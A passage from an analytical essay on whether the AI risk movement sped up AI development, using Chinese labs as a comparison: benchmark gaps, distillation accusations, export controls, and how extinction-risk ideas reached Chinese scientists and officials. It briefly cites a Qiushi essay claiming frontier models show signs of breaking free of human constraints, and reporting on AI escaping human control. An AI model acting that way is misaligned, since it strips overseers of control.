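| Competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
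| Graduate-level science (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Difficult security challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 was close to the American models on the public tests and far behind on the rest. One possible reason is that questions from public tests leak into training data, or that developers tune their models to those tests. Another is that the mathematics test had become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing any scores. Its eight-month estimate of the lag is probably the better one for difficult work that takes many steps, while DeepSeek's may be fair for exam questions.

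### Measurements in per cent

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index makes the gap look almost negligible. It put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's on a leaderboard, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

A percentage gap like this means little without the scale it is measured on. Many leaderboards have users pick the better of two answers and convert the votes into chess-style ratings. Suppose the best model is rated 1,500 and its rival 2.7% lower, at about 1,460. By the usual formula, users would prefer the best model 56% of the time. If the whole scale were 1,000 points lower, the same votes would give ratings of 500 and 460, a gap of 8%. Votes also tend to reflect everyday requests, which many models now handle well.

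Other percentages have the same problem. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. So for early 2026 Stanford and Bloomberg differ by a factor of about four. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. Bloomberg's series presumably uses one scale throughout, so its fall from 15% to 6% is some evidence that the gap narrowed, but it can't be converted into months.

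### Kimi K3 and the end of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was one reason for the excitement that summer. A year earlier, the Chinese frontier had consisted largely of DeepSeek and Alibaba. When CAISI (2025) tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it found that the model was the best from China to date and that the number of capable Chinese companies was growing. K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest but solved 56% of a set of software repair tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-5.

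The British and American governments tested how well K3 could attack computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

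On another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. These tests cover a single field, in which American companies had recently made large advances, so they do not measure the overall lag. But they suggest that general rankings, where K3 did well, overstated how close it was to the American models.

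The most recent estimate is less favourable to China. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing limits on chips and an American crackdown on distillation. A lag of four to nine months at the end of 2026 is not clearly different from Epoch's average of seven months since 2023. All these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released.

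### What a lag can prove

Suppose an advance comes in the United States in month 0 and in China, with American help, in month 7. If help never slows anyone down, China working alone would have needed at least 7 months. The observed lag sets no upper limit on that time, which could have been 8 months or 80.

Now suppose the American advance had come 24 months later. If Chinese companies can only follow, they arrive in month 31. If they could have done the work alone by month 10, they arrive in month 10, well before the Americans. In general,

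China's date = the earlier of its unaided date and the American date + 7 months

| China's unaided date | China's date if the US arrives in month 0 | China's date if the US arrives in month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | Month 7 | Month 10 |
| Month 20 | Month 7 | Month 20 |
| Month 60 | Month 7 | Month 31 |
| Never | Month 7 | Month 31 |

We can observe only the middle column, which is the same in every row, but the rows have very different implications for the acceleration claim. If the AI risk movement was responsible for the 24 months, in the first row it brought the technology only 10 months early, because China would otherwise have supplied it in month 10. In the last two rows it brought the technology the full 24 months early.

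A shorter lag would not settle the question either. If Chinese companies learned to copy in one month, the floor would fall to month 1 and every row would still be possible. More useful evidence comes from work that Chinese teams had already started before there was an American example to copy, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning before o1, or from work they were the first to do.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may be the closest thing to a Chinese first in 2026. Bloomberg's analysts say it reached the top of the global ranking in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. But American companies were already selling coding agents, so Zhipu had improved on something others had shown to work.

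### How knowledge still reaches China

Published papers probably reveal less about frontier American AI than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail but kept o1's method secret. American open-weight models help Chinese labs somewhat, though by 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. People are still a source of American knowledge, but they matter less than in Baidu's California years, since DeepSeek trained most of its own staff. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

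Distillation has become the most disputed channel. A developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek did much the same with its own R1, using its answers to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

A company doesn't need an enormous number of answers. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totaled 4 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions used to first train a model to predict text.

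### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out of OpenAI's paid service in 2024. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of wide-scale distillation, and in April the White House made a similar charge. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, American officials accused the company of intellectual property theft. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

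On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around rules against customers in China. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 was misleading because it left out the value of the data.

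Some of the dates in the claims about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say it distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The models they list include Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. These two could have contributed only to later updates, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period ended. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also listed, were old enough to have helped with the original versions.

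The Moonshot list includes one of OpenAI's small open-weight models, which OpenAI published for others to use. The agencies may well be right about the broad pattern, since American companies can see who sends their models millions of requests, but they were careless in the advisory about which data went into which model. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

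DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its R1 paper, saying that text written by OpenAI's models had got into V3's training data through ordinary web pages. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to scientific self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This defence is slightly at odds with the foreign ministry's.

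The American models on the agencies' lists are versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google DeepMind's Gemini, and Grok, whose maker was founded by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. A Chinese model distilled from these models, meaning trained on their answers, draws directly on risk-linked sources. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, then recent Chinese models are very weak evidence of how China would have done without those sources.

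### Efficiency

Some analysts give Chinese engineers more credit. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had found ways to reduce the complexity of computing attention about tenfold.

An ordinary transformer compares every token with every earlier token, which comes to about 5 billion pairs in a text of 100,000 tokens. Comparing each token with only the 2,000 earlier tokens most likely to matter reduces this to about 200 million pairs, 25 times fewer. The real saving is smaller because the model must first run a quick selection step to find those 2,000. DeepSeek's earlier redesign of attention mainly saved memory, while this one saves computation on long texts.

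Burke thinks that Chinese companies looked for such methods because they were short of chips, while American companies had enough to be wasteful. Distillation cannot easily explain this kind of advance, since a model's answers do not reveal how its attention works. CAISI's tests also support the claim of efficiency. On five of seven tests, V4 cost up to 53% less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model. On the other two, it cost up to 41% more.

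Efficiency and distillation are compatible explanations, because a company can design an efficient model itself and then train it on the outputs of another company's model. Without OpenAI or Anthropic, the company could still design efficient models, but it would have no better model to distill until somebody else built one.

### Liang on computing power

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave another explanation in July 2026, attributing the gap with American companies to computing power. The funding sums in an English transcript of his remarks appear to be ten times too large. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) puts the company's first outside funding, in June, at just over 50 billion yuan. According to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), Liang himself supplied about 20 billion of that, and by October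 DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion more.

Even the correct sum would pay for V3's final training run about 1,300 times. DeepSeek is clearly no longer short of money, if it ever was, so Liang's explanation comes down to the supply of chips. He had an interest in saying so while raising money to buy them, but other evidence partly supports him. The White House estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. Epoch's 2026 data also show large differences in training computation, although the figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative:

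| Model | Released | Training computation (DeepSeek-V3.2 = 1) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 119 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 3.6 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 1 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1.4 | 148 |

GPT-5 used about 16 times as much computation as V3.2, which fits Liang's claim. But six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with little more than a hundredth of the computation, so training computation is evidently not the whole explanation.

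The table leaves out experiments, which the chip shortage may hurt most. A company with plenty of chips can test 50 ideas and find the three that work. A follower that learns which three from a paper, a rumour or a product can skip the other 47. So Chinese models may look cheap partly because American companies paid for the failed experiments. On this view, Liang is right that more chips would move Chinese companies closer to the front. But a Chinese company working alone would have needed many more chips than it actually used, so its unaided date could be well after month 7.

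### Export controls

China's chip shortage is partly a result of American policy. The October 2022 rules that stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China also restricted chipmaking machines, and a year later the United States extended the rules to the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. These controls distort the comparison because, with the same engineers, money and data, Chinese AI would have been more capable without them. The distortion is worse if the AI risk movement helped bring the controls about, because then advocacy both sped up American AI and slowed down Chinese AI, and the gap between them overstates how much it sped up American AI.

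The movement had some part in this. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. The next year Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn, who was active in effective altruism, argued for controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democratic countries for advanced chips. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, took technology posts in the White House in 2021, and Chhabra was still there when the rules came out. In January 2025, days after R1's release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for stronger controls.

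That is good evidence of access, but the controls might have happened anyway. The first Trump administration, which had few ties to the movement, had already cut the phone maker Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands to keep its best chipmaking machines out of China. Officials in both administrations worried about China's military, and would have done so without a theory about AGI. The movement may have had more influence on the design of the rules, especially their focus on chips for training large AI models, than on the decision to restrict China.

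If the movement did contribute to the controls, the floor argument no longer holds, because it assumes that American influence never slows China down. Suppose the controls delayed Chinese companies by three months. With the same American help and no controls, they would have matched the advance in month 4 instead of month 7. The floor on China's unaided date then falls to month 4. The actual delay is unknown, and the pressure to be efficient may have offset part of it.

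The crackdown on distillation could eventually provide a better test. The three agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly degrade the answers they receive. If these measures work and the Chinese lag grows, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays the same, Chinese companies depended on it less than the agencies think. Ahmed's estimate of a lag of up to nine months is slight evidence of a growing lag, but the chip shortage could produce the same result, and two months is too short to tell.

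### Chinese models in the United States

Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, and American companies run them because they are cheap. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that recent GLM and Kimi models handle reasonably well about 75% of the engineering tasks his firm tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. American models are still better at the most complex tasks. The Chinese models also vary in popularity. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 did in its own.

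In July 2026 Beijing in turn accused American companies of training models on Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Such training is usually legal where the Chinese developer has published the weights under a permissive licence.

American companies save money by using Kimi to write software, but this does little to advance the frontier. The methods that Chinese labs publish may matter more. Any American developer can use DeepSeek's designs for attention and reinforcement learning, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose enough about their models for outsiders to know whether they have used them. If they have, part of the recent American progress came from China, and the two countries are even harder to treat as separate cases.

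## When AI risk ideas reached Chinese AI

China is a useful comparison only for the years when the AI risk movement had little influence there, which is when its AI industry took shape. Baidu's leaders heard the movement's arguments in 2015 and carried on as before, and effective altruism barely existed in the country. The situation changed around 2023, when Chinese scientists began signing international statements about human extinction. By November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal was warning that AI could threaten human survival.

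### Ng, Li and the warnings of 2015

In early 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replies that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either could be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference the following March. He added that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

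Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and his example was translation. Programs trained on nearly all the matching English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Somebody who reasons like this has little cause to fear AI or to spend a fortune on a bigger language model. Ng's scepticism about AGI may therefore help explain why Baidu never bet on larger language models as OpenAI did, although he left the company before its main scaling study came out.

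Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, heard the argument even more publicly when he interviewed Musk and Bill Gates in March 2015 at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference of politicians and business leaders in southern China. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) summarised the conversation in *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). Musk compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain, and wanted vastly more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI. Gates agreed and recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that had become one of the movement's main texts. Liu's *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (2015), published the same day in the state newspaper China Daily, mentioned the book, and a Chinese translation came out that year.

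AI risk ideas had reached the top of Baidu by early 2015, through famous businessmen who took them from the Western movement. The ideas seem to have had no effect on the company's AI work. Robin Li, its chief executive, had just proposed the state-backed China Brain project, and that December Baidu's California lab published Deep Speech 2.

The AI risk movement could also have influenced Chinese AI through money and staff. Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime had so much money from customers and investors that a small grant from the movement would have made little difference. The best-known staff link is Dario Amodei, who worked at Baidu's lab before safety became one of his main interests.

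### Effective altruism in China

The movement knew it had little presence in China. In 2018 Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse wrote a guide to China-related careers for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. According to Giving Compass's summary, they saw an opportunity because few effective altruists knew the country well. They mainly advised specialists to help Western organisations coordinate with Chinese work on AI safety.

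The guide also warned against trying to build a broad effective altruist community in China. Some people in the movement later blamed this caution for delaying translations for years. The movement faced practical obstacles too. The Chinese government did not let foreign charities raise money in the country, and there was little tradition there to support the movement's usual appeal to give to charities in Africa. Two of the movement's favourite books on catastrophic risk, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, eventually appeared in Chinese.

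In April 2023 the LessWrong user Lao Mein looked through the Chinese forums on effective altruism, rationality and AI safety. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* reports that most participants were expatriates or lived outside China, and that most posts were in English and largely repeated or translated Western ideas. In October 2026, *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) welcomed a few recent translation projects as important steps towards raising awareness of AI safety in China, which suggests that the effort was still at an early stage.

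These are impressions from individuals, not surveys. Many Chinese engineers read English and some had worked in California, so a number of them must have come across LessWrong or Bostrom. But the acceleration claim depends on such writing leading billionaires to fund laboratories, not just on engineers having read it.

### How the worry spread

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how concern about catastrophic risk spread among Chinese experts and officials. The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. All the dates below except the last come from it. The last column is a judgement about how the ideas travelled, and several entries are mixed.

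| Date | Event | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | A small group of Chinese scientists becomes concerned | Chinese scientists |
| 2021 | The science ministry's ethical norms call for AI to stay under human control | The state, with academic advisers |
| May 2023 | Chinese academics and business leaders sign a statement on extinction risk | The Western movement |
| October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists publish an open letter from Oxford | The Western movement and Chinese scientists |
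| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | The British and Chinese governments |
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs safety commitments at a summit in Seoul | Foreign governments |
| July 2024 | Party leaders call for a system to supervise AI safety | The state |
| February 2025 | China presents its safety institute network in Paris | Chinese scientists, with state support |
| November 2026 | The Party journal *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival | The state |

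The 2021 norms use language similar to the movement's, but they are weak evidence of its influence. In those years Chinese regulators cared most about what people could read and watch. They wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, then for deepfakes, and in 2023 for chatbots, whose safety tests focused mainly on politically sensitive answers. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean that a model won't escape human control or that it won't embarrass the Party.

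The May 2023 statement came directly from the Western movement. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, wrote the one-sentence statement, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the Chinese signatories. He sits on a national committee on AI governance and has also warned the UN Security Council about extinction from AI.

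The October letter came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, is one of the main conveners. He was just as blunt at a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, where he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". As a convener with a great reputation to lose, Yao should not be treated as a mouthpiece for Western activists.

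Concordia AI, which organises discussions of AI safety from Beijing, is closer to the movement. Its founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote the 2018 careers guide, so this route from effective altruism into China runs through one person. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Zhang Yaqin, who was Baidu's president in its deep learning years, later served as a senior adviser to the same report.

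Singer and colleagues conclude that these meetings and statements made catastrophic risk a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, although economic growth still came first. By their account, the ideas usually reached the state indirectly, after people in or near the movement had put extinction on the international agenda and well-connected Chinese scientists had taken it up. The state then adopted the parts that suited it.

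### The institute network and the company commitments

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. Seven months later, at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference, several Chinese panellists responding to Max Tegmark welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of the movement's organisations. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes and seemed to compete to become China's national institute.

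The government avoided choosing between them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua. Its Chinese name puts development before safety. In its launch document, the association called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yet Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the British institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year.

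So far, the association has mainly represented China abroad, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the Party supports it largely for that reason. The association is good evidence that scientists worried about AI risk had gained status, but much weaker evidence that anyone trained a model differently.

The company commitments have a similar weakness. At Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries, including Zhipu, promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures. 01.AI and MiniMax signed around the time of the Paris summit. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry produced a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese companies find it hard to ignore a ministry's guidance, so their signatures are little evidence of what their managers believe. DeepSeek still released V4 in April 2026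 after signing, and raised tens of billions of yuan to develop its AI further.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official warning came in November 2026, in an essay on AI governance published in *Qiushi* under the pen name Qing Yuan. The essay argues that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, who called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

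The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay and comes after deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow down and wants companies to have room to experiment. Qing Yuan also criticises countries that impose export controls, and suggests that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

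Two months earlier, other officials were sending a different message. After a week of warnings from Silicon Valley, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Beijing had rebuffed what it saw as fearmongering. An essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, ranked deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention extinction. That same week, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers had raised. The state had evidently not settled on one view. Some Chinese readers took the *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own opinion.

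The essay reached readers through the state, but the idea probably started elsewhere. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the movement later made it one of its central concepts. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the next part of the sentence, about AI developing goals its makers did not intend, summarizes the movement's main argument. Qing Yuan gives no source for it. Chinese scientists such as Zeng are the most likely to have passed the idea on, since China Daily had published his case for putting safety first with superintelligence in February, though with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

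### Believing in AGI without fearing it

In China, belief in AGI, worry about catastrophe and membership of the AI risk movement have mostly occurred separately. People often confuse the three, which is easy to do because many of the movement's members combine them.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the best example of belief without visible worry. His remarks to investors leaked in July 2026. An investor told Li Lei and Wen Menghua that the meeting took place in May (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温, 2026). The Chinese news site ifeng published 52 of the remarks, warning that some wording might differ slightly from the original. Liang described progress as climbing a staircase: the previous year's step was reasoning in writing, the current one is agents that carry out tasks, and the next is a model that keeps learning after its training ends.

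Liang expects a "gradual singularity", when models can do everything people can, including developing more advanced models. AI would then speed up AI research. He already wanted DeepSeek's next model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek's own developers, because he thought this the fastest way to AGI.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky regard AI that improves AI as one of the most dangerous steps, while Liang presented it to investors as a stage in a business plan. The restraint he often talked about meant giving up profit and side products to improve DeepSeek's chances of building AGI. His use of the word "singularity" doesn't link him to the movement, because science fiction writers and technology enthusiasts had spread the word long before DeepSeek existed, and the movement's first institute had borrowed it from them.

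The title of DeepSeek's first language-model paper, *DeepSeek LLM: Scaling Open-Source Language Models with Longtermism*, published in January 2024, has caused similar confusion. In effective altruism, longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and it is one of the main arguments for working on extinction risk. But the paper's abstract refers only to developing open models with a long-term perspective. Chinese investors and founders commonly use the equivalent term, *changqi zhuyi*, for the patience to hold good investments for years instead of chasing quick returns. DeepSeek almost certainly meant the word in this sense, since it grew out of a hedge fund.

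DeepSeek is not the only Chinese company to take AGI seriously. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming. That view became hard to defend after Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, as covered in an NBC News report listed in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). According to jacquesthibs, by late 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI a very plain idea. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in something far beyond it, which would explain some of their calm. Alibaba is an exception, since it has embraced superintelligence too. Most of the Chinese enthusiasm for AGI became visible after ChatGPT, when AGI was much easier to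 imagine, so it is poor evidence about who would have paid for GPT-3.

Some people in Chinese AI also worry about the technology without belonging to the AI risk movement. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that runs models on chips, published a gloomy blog post that spread widely. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his own work within a year and fears a future in which a few companies control the most advanced systems. He compares the competition to an arms race that he can't leave, because rivals would end his career anyway if he stopped. But he particularly distrusts Anthropic, the company most closely tied to the movement, and his remedy is cheap, open AI for everyone, which many people in the movement would consider dangerous.

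### What the dates rule out

Baidu was using deep learning by 2012, Tang's group overtook Facebook at face recognition in 2014, and Inspur matched GPT-3's training computation in October 2021. The extinction statement, the dialogues, the company commitments and the safety network all came later, so they can't have caused these developments. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the discussion of a Chinese safety institute three and a half years after it helped release its first large model.

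The dates alone can't rule out influence on Baidu after early 2015, because Ng and Li had both heard the movement's case by then. The better evidence against it is that Ng publicly rejected the argument and Baidu kept to its existing plans. The dates also can't rule out influence that came through a technology such as GPT-3. The movement therefore had almost no direct influence inside China until at least 2021, though it did have indirect influence through American research.

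From 2023 onwards the comparison has a further problem, because Chinese AI also had direct contact with risk ideas. The distortion is probably still small, because the Chinese companies already existed and the methods were already available when these ideas arrived. The ideas could also have slowed the companies down, but there is no clear sign that they did before the end of 2026.

That could change quickly. Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua supplies talent to many of China's leading AI start-ups, so his views may reach the people who build the models. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though the short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. If the guardrails become limits on training, fear of catastrophe will directly affect the pace of AI in both countries, and China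 will no longer be a comparison case.
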